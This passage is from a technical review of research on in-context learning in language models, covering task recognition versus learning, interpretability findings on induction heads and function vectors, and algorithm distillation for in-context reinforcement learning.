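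Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to eight examples, updating either all its weights or only the value matrix of one layer, where the earlier constructions suggested an inner model might be. They then compared the ten most likely tokens under each method. These overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between either prompt and a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On news topics, its accuracy was 42% after eight examples and took 512 to reach 69%, which was roughly the accuracy of prompting with a few examples. Nobody can check every subset of LLaMA's weights this way, so a smaller inner model could still exist elsewhere.

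### Recognising a task or learning it

If eight examples in a prompt work as well as hundreds used for fine-tuning, the model probably already had much of the needed knowledge. Blaine's post illustrates this with a prompt that lists the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany. No learning algorithm could derive "Berlin" from "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The model learned that fact in pretraining, and the examples only show that the user wants a correct answer and not, say, another quiz question.

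Researchers can distinguish this kind of task recognition from task learning by altering the labels in the examples. Suppose the examples are film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" at random. A model that relies on the link between reviews and labels has nothing to learn from them, but one that only needs to recognise the task can still use the reviews and the two possible answers. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that random labels barely hurt the performance of the models they tested, which is evidence that the models were recognising the task rather than learning it.

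To test the opposite case, researchers flip the labels, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". A model that learns from these pairs will give flipped answers, while one that relies on its existing idea of the task will answer as usual. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models followed the flipped labels. Ding and colleagues interpret the two results together as a shift from recall in small and medium-sized models towards something more like an algorithm in large ones. Also in 2023, Jane Pan and colleagues set out to measure the ability to recall a task separately from the ability to learn from the pairs.

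Theoretical work from the same period tended to support task recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed, like Xie and colleagues, that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and proved that a model can then pick up such a task efficiently from examples in its prompt. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it, though this conclusion depends on the task being in the mixture.

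These label experiments tested models that are now more than three years old. In the more recent *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm, which would work on any symbols regardless of the model's training data.

### Tasks with a known best answer

Familiar tasks such as judging reviews make it hard to tell what a model learned from the prompt. Several groups have instead tested language models on artificial data, as in the experiments on small transformers, but without first training the models on such data.

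Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Given the data so far, its forecast for the next item must equal its forecast for any later item:

$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

The ideal coin predictor has this martingale property. After three heads and a tail, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. Now let it invent the next toss itself and treat the result as data. An invented head raises the forecast to 5/7 and an invented tail lowers it to 4/7, but the average is unchanged:

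$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A predictor can't learn anything about a coin from tosses it generated itself. If its forecasts drift on average as it adds generated tosses, it is using its own output as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. This would matter to a drug company that used a language model to simulate the remaining patients in a half-finished trial, because the model's estimate of the drug's effect could shift as it generated more patients.

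Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on synthetic data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian learner's forecasts don't drift on average as it generates more data and conditions on it. The property held over short runs of generated data, but in some settings the forecasts drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data at the rate Bayesian learning predicts. They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

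That conclusion is too broad. The test assumes that the order of the items is irrelevant to the learner, but order often matters in the documents a language model is trained on, since stories develop and topics change. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for a coin wearing down would also fail the test, even though its inference was correct. The experiments rule out a model that treats the items in its prompt as independent draws from one fixed source, but they are compatible with Bayesian inference over kinds of document, which Xie and colleagues proposed.

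The drift is no help to the simplest gradient-descent account either. Suppose a model moves its forecast $p$ a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new toss $x$:

$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,(x - p)$$

If the model draws $x$ from its own forecast, $x$ equals $p$ on average, so the expected change is zero. This online rule depends on the order of the tosses, but it passes the martingale test, which the language models failed.

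de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from a formal definition of learning from computer science. Roughly, a learner must be likely to end up nearly right on new inputs, given enough examples from the same source. De Wynter argues that in-context learning fits this definition, but that only experiments can establish how well it works. The study covered four language models and nine families of tasks built from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings with an even number of 1s. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with anything from no examples to 100 in the prompt and in several prompt styles. De Wynter also tested inputs that were increasingly unlike the examples.

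Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the models' scores moved closer together. A few examples should usually be enough to identify a familiar task, so a steady rise over this range suggests that the models were also extracting information about the rule itself.

The clearest evidence from recent models comes from Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, where a formula called the kernel controls how smooth the functions are. Each prompt contained up to 49 noisy input-output pairs as text, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. They used 200 functions for each of four kernels, with inputs of one to four numbers. They tested three sizes of Qwen-3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, and compared them with models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral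 families.

Akata and colleagues compared Qwen-3's errors with those of two reference methods. Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel is the best possible predictor on average. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the output of the closest input in the prompt, represents a model that only looks things up. Qwen-3's errors fell as examples accumulated, generally approached those of Gaussian process regression and stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions did better than the 8-billion one but did not differ from each other.

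The nearest-neighbour rule is a weak baseline here because Akata and colleagues gave the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001. Copying an output also copies its noise, so even with a neighbour at exactly the same input, the expected error is as large as that of always answering zero. Beating this rule therefore doesn't prove that a model has fitted the function. The fall in error with more examples is better evidence, especially as it was steeper for smoother functions, where each example gives more information about nearby points. In some conditions, the language models beat the Gaussian process after a few examples. That can't be a real advantage over the correct posterior, so it must come from chance or an imperfect baseline.

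Akata and colleagues also examined what kind of function the models' predictions assume. On one-dimensional problems, the predictions were most probable under a kernel for rough functions. They caution that such comparisons tend to favour rough kernels, because these spread their probability widely. The same test also favoured rough kernels when they applied it to a Gaussian process that assumed smooth functions. After they corrected for this effect, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the language models' predictions better, though these kernels still related outputs only over short distances.

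In the last experiment, the researchers added a small set of weights to the 8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them on smooth functions, using either supervised examples or reinforcement learning. Both methods moved the model's errors on new smooth functions closer to the ideal. With both, the model learned each new function from its prompt, but the weights determined how many examples it needed.

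### Which versions of the claim survive

In the models tested, prompting with examples is not equivalent to fine-tuning on them, because the two procedures give different accuracies and different output distributions. The internal similarity that Dai and colleagues reported is also largely present in untrained networks. Full-batch gradient descent on a hidden inner model does not exactly describe a causal model either, because it can't reproduce the effects of the order of the examples.

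Ding and colleagues suggest a more modest version, in which deep representations from pretraining may work together with a shallow predictor that the model fits to the examples in its prompt. This would explain both the recall of known facts and the falling error on new functions, and it resembles what von Oswald and colleagues found in small transformers trained on nonlinear sequences. The predictor might use online gradient descent, but it might equally use some form of kernel regression, which can have almost the same learning curve. The function-learning results show that recent models can fit new data in context, but not which algorithm they use.

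Von Oswald, first author on one of the small-scale papers, replied to another forum post that the paper's claim was limited to attention-only transformers and the simple problems it had studied. He wrote that he was looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models.

One reader of Blaine's post suggested that a model might predict each token of the prompt internally, compare the prediction with the actual token, and pass the error forward to improve later predictions. This would give the inner learner a natural loss, the one used in pretraining. Another reader pointed to the tuned lens, which trains a simple read-out at each layer to predict the next token. These predictions get better from layer to layer. Blaine answered that later layers would be more accurate in any deep network, whether or not it was refining a single prediction. A better sign of refinement would be one read-out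 that worked at every layer. In the published measurements, read-outs lost only a little accuracy when applied to other layers, but they tended to lose more the farther apart the layers were.

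## Components that do in-context learning inside pretrained models

Behavioural tests do not show which algorithm a language model runs, so interpretability researchers look for the parts of the network that improve its answers when the prompt contains examples. Most of the parts they have found are attention heads. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own key, query and value matrices, and each head adds its output to the vector at the current position. Researchers can therefore change one head and leave the others alone.

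### Removing and transplanting activations

A head's output may contain information that the rest of the network never uses. To test this, researchers intervene during the forward pass. In an ablation, they replace the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measure how much worse the model performs. In activation patching, they record an activation while the model processes one prompt and insert it while the model processes another.

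Suppose one prompt pairs countries with their capitals, and a second pairs the same countries with the wrong capitals. If copying an attention head's output from the first run into the second makes the model name the right capital, that output carried information the second prompt lacked. The rank-one identity can't provide this kind of evidence, because it restates the effect of any prompt as a change of weights without showing which parts of the model caused it.

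### Induction heads

The best understood of these components are induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates them with the sequence ABCAB, where the next token should be C. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector at C now also records that B came before it.
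2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B forms a query that matches any position preceded by a B. It therefore attends to C.
3. The induction head copies C into its output, which raises the probability that C comes next.

Induction heads work for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, in the same period that induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

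One-layer models showed neither change, as expected if the mechanism requires one head to use another's output. Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a key could combine information from a token and the one before it. One-layer models now improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models, so the evidence there was correlational.

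In a model with 13 billion parameters, one attention head that copied random sequences also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct category. A head like this matches by meaning, much like a nearest-neighbour rule, and can apply a category defined only in the prompt.

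Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head is a special case of a gradient step. Starting from zero weights, their one-layer construction adds up the answers in the prompt, each weighted by the dot product of its input and the test input. If each token is a vector with a single 1, in a different position for each token, the dot product is 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. In ABCAB, the input-answer pairs are the neighbours (A, B), (B, C), (C, A) and (A, B). When the test input is B, only (B, C) contributes, so the prediction is C.

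The equivalence is exact here, but it is little evidence of error correction. When the weights start at zero, the first prediction is zero, so the error on each example equals its answer, and copying the answers is the same as correcting the errors. The two differ only from the second step on, when a gradient-based learner subtracts its current prediction from each answer. Finding an induction head doesn't show that a model does this subtraction.

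### Vectors that carry a task

An induction head retrieves an answer that is already in the prompt, so it can't directly explain why a model continues "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether the model first condenses the examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query.

They replaced the query with an unrelated one, such as "Plum", and recorded the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and inserted the recorded vector at the same layer. The later layers had no access to the examples, and the vector came from a prompt that didn't mention corn. This kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting across 18 tasks and several models with up to 30 billion parameters. Without the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

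The inserted vector could also override examples that were still in the prompt. When the examples mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they selected the 10 heads out of 448 with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

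$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on that task. They then added the vector about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
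|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J was given "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, it never produced that word's antonym. With the antonym vector added, it did so 61% of the time. Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect, so the vector probably doesn't contain the answer. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a procedure that later layers carry out.

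*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how large this task signal is. It starts from a regression model in which the true weights vary along only a few directions, so a learner has few quantities to estimate. The team then looked for a similarly small set of directions in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations such as country to capital. They selected the 73 of 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 that varied most consistently with the target outputs. Patching only these from a run with good examples raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap to the 66.0% reached with the examples themselves. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. In a separate test, inserting the selected directions from another relation switched the model's answer to the one for that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random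 directions.

This doesn't establish that the 73 dimensions encode the relation. Layer 30 is near the end of the 32-layer network, and both runs used the same query, so the patch may have copied a nearly finished answer. Hendel's use of a dummy query rules that out for task vectors. Tang and colleagues don't claim to have recovered the full mechanism.

### Which heads matter for few-shot answers

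Researchers had separately proposed induction heads and function-vector heads as the main source of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still correlated, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads.

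This correlation probably confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much few-shot accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more, and the gap widened with model size.

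On Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, because repeating a name from earlier in a text and inferring a task from ten examples are different abilities. The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, although on different tasks from those tested, and selected induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens.

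*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rely more on induction heads when they gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks, both in these models and in a standard one.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads and then lost that behaviour, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and the study did not include removing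 induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads would still develop.

Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide what its members do. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether their sum exceeded 7. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the correct answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one model, removing both groups left the average preference for the correct label almost unchanged, as if neither mattered. Before the removal, that model was right only 54.6% of the time with two possible answers, so we can learn little from its heads about successful rule learning.

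### Signals that resemble reward-prediction errors

The most direct evidence of an error signal comes from a task with rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game with two choices per round. The first choice, left or right, led to one of two states and earned no reward. The second earned a reward that depended on both choices. After seven rounds of random play, the model chose for itself and often found the best pair of choices. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

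Q-learning fitted the larger model's choices better than a rule that considers only immediate rewards did. Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, rather than the value of each state under a fixed policy. Its TD error is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, minus the current estimate.

To look for the TD error inside the model, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation vector as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret. One feature in block 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. When they set it to zero, the model earned less reward and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature in the same block with the lowest correlation didn't make the model's choices less like Q-learning.

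In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a grid. Some features each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD errors, and switching off four of them made the predictions significantly worse. In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Switching off the feature that best matched a TD error for learning the network's layout reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

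These interventions show that the model uses the features, but not that it calculates them by subtracting an expectation from an outcome, or that they update a stored estimate. The correlation of 0.58 was the highest among the features of all 80 blocks, and it accounts for only about a third of the variation. A feature that responds to surprising rewards would also correlate with the TD error. On the random walk, however, a simple measure of surprise matched the features much less well (0.18 against 0.60), which is evidence against that explanation for that task. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the circuit that produces these signals and that they tested only one model.

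### Correcting errors or finding a known task

For familiar tasks, the evidence mostly supports task recognition, since the vector for capitals works on countries that weren't in the examples. But a model could have learned antonyms, capitals and translation in pretraining, so these experiments were unlikely to reveal a mechanism for learning new tasks.

The way examples combine is consistent with both gradient descent and Bayesian inference. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the function vector of a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. The first step of gradient descent is a sum over examples, and in Bayesian inference each independent example adds its log-likelihood to the evidence for a task. The heads also attended more to examples that identified the task clearly. For instance, "Paris → Paris" fits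 both copying a word and capitalising it, so it should count for less than "paris → Paris". A Bayesian learner would weight the two this way without calculating a prediction error.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates attention heads that recognise the set of possible answers from heads that help choose the correct one. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples, while the selection heads attend more to the query. Induction heads overlap with the recognition heads, which may be why removing induction heads can reduce accuracy. Recognition and selection can therefore depend on different parts of a model, but this does not show that the selection heads fit a new rule by reducing an error.

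Hendel and colleagues don't explain how the network's weights form or use a task vector, and they tested only tasks with one-token answers. Yin and Steinhardt leave open what the remaining induction heads do in a fully trained model. None of these studies traces how a large model fits an unfamiliar numerical function, as Qwen-3 appeared to do with random functions. A gradient-based learner would be most useful for fitting such functions, and a stored task would help least.

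## Training a model to imitate a learning algorithm

Nobody designed language models to run a learning algorithm, which is one reason it is hard to find one inside them. Other researchers deliberately train transformers on records of learning. A model that learns to predict an agent's next action at every stage, as the agent improves over thousands of attempts at a task, may acquire the agent's way of improving along with its skills. Duan and colleagues' network that copied the Gittins strategy was an early case, but that strategy is a fixed formula for choosing which slot machine to play. Algorithm distillation extends the idea to agents that learn by changing their own weights.

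### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a separate RL agent, the teacher, on each of many related tasks. They saved everything the teacher observed, did and earned, from its first aimless episodes to its last competent ones. They then trained one transformer, the student, to predict the actions in all these histories. With $N$ tasks and $T$ steps per history, the loss is

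$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $o_t^{(n)}$ is the observation at step $t$ of task $n$, $a_t^{(n)}$ is the teacher's action, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is ordinary behavioural cloning, except that the input reaches back over several episodes.

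Suppose a model is trained to predict the moves of a teacher, a learning algorithm that wanders around a dark room for many episodes, finds the goal in a corner, and then moves differently because of that discovery. A model that receives only the current episode can't tell whether the teacher has found the goal yet, so it must predict a blend of aimless and purposeful moves. With earlier episodes in its input, it can predict better by inferring what the teacher has learned and how that will change its behaviour. After training, the experimenters fix the model's weights and put it in a new task with an empty history. The model acts as it predicts a learner would, and the results are added to the history for its next prediction.

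The strength of this argument depends on how much of the teacher's improvement fits in the input. RL agents usually improve slowly, so over a few consecutive episodes a model could predict almost as well by assuming that the teacher's skill stays constant. Laskin and colleagues found the first signs of in-context learning with a context about one episode long, and needed two to four episodes for near-optimal results.

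They tested the method in five environments.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | What differs between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Find the best of 10 arms in 100 pulls | Which arms pay |
| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | Position of the goal |
| Dark Room (Hard) | The same on a 17 × 17 grid, with only one reward per episode | Position of the goal |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door | Positions of both |
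| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze, using camera images | Position of the platform |

The student improved within its context in all five environments. In the dark rooms it matched an RL² agent that had trained on the tasks for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of that agent's performance. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible tasks, and after training on fewer than 2,000 of them, the student reached near-optimal performance on mostly new ones. Students trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing in context on new tasks, and those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little. As in Raventós's regression experiments, learning new tasks in context depended on the variety of the training tasks.

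For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained an identical transformer on expert play alone, and it mostly failed to learn in context. Experts in the training data already know where the goal is, so their records don't show the searching and recovery from failure that a new task requires. The researchers also gave each model a record of a half-trained agent's play to start from. The expert-trained model stayed at roughly that agent's level, while the model trained on whole learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

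The student also learned from far fewer episodes than its teachers, but the histories it trained on already showed faster learning per episode. In the dark rooms, each teacher ran 100 copies of itself in parallel, and the researchers saved each copy's history separately. Each history therefore shows improvement that came partly from the other 99 copies' experience. In another experiment, the teacher had only one copy, but the researchers kept only every tenth episode, which compressed 2,000 episodes of learning into 200. In the parallel case, the student can't be reproducing its teacher's weight updates, because those used experience missing from the student's input. It must improve in some other way, perhaps by using knowledge of what this family of tasks is like.

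### Predicting the best action

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the best action instead of imitating a learning algorithm. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a state $s$ and a dataset $D$ of interactions with a task, which can come from random play, and predicts the best action in $s$. The experimenters can supply the correct answer during training because they know the task.

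Nothing in this training rewards exploration, but the model explores anyway. Suppose the pulls so far imply a 70% chance that machine A is better than machine B. Among training tasks with such data, 70% carry the label A, so the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If a program then draws the action from the model's output, it tries B 30% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the exploration stops. In general, the ideal output is

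$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,\pi^*_\tau(a \mid s)$$

where $\tau$ is a task and $\pi^*_\tau$ is the best policy for it. This is posterior prediction applied to expert advice. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the implied procedure in three steps: form a posterior over tasks, sample one task from it, and act as would be best in that task. The procedure is called posterior sampling, and for bandits it is the same as Thompson sampling.

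If a task takes many steps and the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, a model that samples afresh at every step will move back and forth near the middle. To prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, Lee and colleagues also gave the model its own earlier moves in the episode, presented as if an expert had chosen them. After one step to the left, the model then acts as if the goal were on the left and keeps going that way. Their experiments left out these earlier moves, a simplification they describe as an approximation.

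On bandits with five arms, DPT matched Thompson sampling and UCB, the standard algorithm that favours uncertain options. It also held up when rewards were noisier than in training. In another experiment, a few hidden features determined every arm's payout. The training data came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored these features, yet DPT did much better than that algorithm and nearly as well as one that knew the features in advance. On 20 dark-room goals held out of training, DPT earned 61.5 after receiving records of random play that had earned 1.1 on average.

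So DPT can outperform the algorithm that produced its data. But its labels came from a better source than the data did, because they gave the best action for every training task. Lee and colleagues relaxed this requirement by taking the labels from agents trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm, and lost little performance. The labels still came from a better source, because the trained agents provided them, while the datasets came from the agents' whole training runs.

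### What the guarantees cover

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analysed both methods together. They proved that a model trained this way approaches the teacher's behaviour given the history, averaged over everything the teacher knows that the model can't observe. This average is the teacher's own algorithm in algorithm distillation, and Thompson sampling in DPT, where the teacher knows the task.

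For algorithm distillation with rewards between $-1$ and 1, the difference between the student's and the teacher's expected total reward over $T$ steps is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$c\,T^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training histories, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different algorithms the chosen type of transformer can express, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of these is from the teacher, and $c$ is a constant. The first term shrinks with more histories but grows with the factor $T^2$, so doubling the number of steps requires at least 16 times as many histories to keep the term the same.

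The bound applies in both directions, so it guarantees imitation rather than good performance. Lin and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate a poor algorithm will perform poorly, however many histories there are. With DPT, the algorithm that gathers the data can be poor, but more histories are needed the more its behaviour differs from that of Thompson sampling.

Lin and colleagues constructed transformers that implement exploration algorithms, including LinUCB, which fits a linear model to the rewards and adds a bonus for uncertain actions. The LinUCB construction needs a number of layers that grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so the transformer's depth limits how long it can keep learning.

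All of this assumes the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks and last the same number of steps. Lee and colleagues' guarantee allows a different mix of tasks in testing, but it weakens in proportion to the largest ratio of a task's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. Like the bound for a Bayesian predictor, it doesn't cover tasks that never occurred in training.

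### How far the test tasks differ

Most later work has stayed close to the original design. In 2023, Ilya Zisman and colleagues replaced the learning histories with artificial ones. They replaced a competent policy's actions with random ones, then gradually reduced the share of random actions so that the record resembled that of an agent improving. Students trained on these records improved in context on new goals in familiar environments. This method made the data much easier to produce. It also weakens the case that students acquire their teacher's learning algorithm, because no learning algorithm produced these records.

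Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, applied algorithm distillation to simulated robots. They used Mamba, an architecture whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the input, whereas a transformer's grows with the square of the length. This let them fit a teacher's entire history, thinned out by a fixed factor, into the context. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four kinds of task, and a robot that had to match a hidden running speed learned only when the context held the full thinned history. The students trained on 15 to 70 tasks of each kind. The test tasks used the same robot and physics as the training tasks and differed only in a target position, a speed or a direction.

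OmniRL, a 2025 model, was trained on a large collection of randomly generated worlds, each with its own states, transitions and rewards. It then learned standard benchmark games that weren't in the collection in context, though it didn't outperform well-tuned PPO agents trained on each game. These games differed more from the training tasks than a new goal in a familiar room does, but the model handles only discrete states and actions.

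To build a general-purpose learner, Louis Kirsch and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on the learning histories of a single simulated robot, the four-legged Ant. They scrambled the robot's sensors and controls differently in each history, so the model had to work out from context what each input meant and what each control did. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *One for All* that the model then adapted to a robot arm, a running robot and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. These tests were the furthest from the training data of any in the group, since both the bodies and the goals were new. Critics have asked for basic comparisons, such as the performance of a random policy on the same tasks, and note that the PPO teacher performed poorly.

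He and colleagues looked for a reason such transfer could work. They constructed attention layers that run a form of temporal-difference learning in which similar states share value estimates, then applied them to five robot-arm tasks, such as placing an object on a shelf. Training adjusted only the scale of each layer's update. A model tuned on one task transferred well among four of the tasks but failed on the fifth, pressing a button, which needed a different measure of similarity. Although the tasks differ considerably, the model only estimated how well a given policy would do and never chose actions itself.

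### A skill or a way of learning

An early forum post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, argued that Laskin's results don't require a model that could learn whatever an RL algorithm could, although the phrase *in-context reinforcement learning* suggests one. Dark Room has 81 possible goals, and when an episode ends in a reward, its last position is the goal. A student could therefore do well with a simple rule: return to the last rewarded position, or wander if there isn't one. The post's author would have been more impressed if a student trained on Dark Room had learned to collect keys and unlock boxes.

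The same rule explains why expert data failed. Every expert episode ends in a reward, so a model trained on these episodes has no chance to learn what a missing reward means. It might pick one goal position from its training data and keep returning to it.

This account is plausible but not established, since nobody appears to have looked for the rule inside the trained networks. It also fits some of Laskin's experiments less well than others. In the bandit experiment, the rewards were mostly on odd-numbered arms in 95% of training tasks and on even-numbered arms in 95% of test tasks. The student did nearly as well as its teacher, UCB, and clearly better than an RL² agent. A fixed preference for odd arms would have failed. Still, 5% of training tasks had the reversed pattern, and exploring ten arms requires little more than tracking averages and counts.

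Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the more general objection that these studies don't show whether the student learned a task from its teacher or learned how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video-game opponent may then win in five minutes because they know the opponent's weak point, but they may be no better at working out how to beat the next one. By this reasoning, a student that improves faster than its teacher hasn't necessarily learned to learn. An RL algorithm can discover strategies that nobody has shown it, and Byrnes says he has seen no student do this. The objection is part of his wider argument that imitation can't reproduce long-term learning.

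### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes proposes a test that needs only one environment. The student trains on histories of the teacher's learning that are cut off well before the teacher reaches its best performance, then runs for longer than those histories lasted. If the student has learned the teacher's method of improving, its performance should keep rising past anything in its training data, as the teacher's would have. If it has learned only the strategies in the data, its performance should level off near the level reached at the end of the histories.

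Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers to convergence, so we can't answer this question from their experiments. The teachers' final performance was slightly better than the student's. Beaussant and Mounsif also treated the teacher's final score as the upper limit, and their students fell short of it on three of the four kinds of task. Kirsch's student earned more reward than its PPO teacher over the same number of episodes, but the student's training data probably included later episodes in which the teacher had improved.

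No published study seems to have run the test as Byrnes describes it. Zisman and colleagues came close, since some of their artificial histories stopped while the policy was still noisy. They report that students could earn about twice as much reward as the best policy in such data. But the data already contained the competent policy's moves, mixed with random ones, so a student could improve by leaving out the random moves without discovering anything. A reader who replied to Byrnes tried a smaller version of the test by training a small recurrent network to imitate the first 50 pulls of UCB on a bandit. The network reportedly kept learning up to the hundredth pull, twice as long as the sequences it was trained on, though UCB applies the same short formula at every pull.

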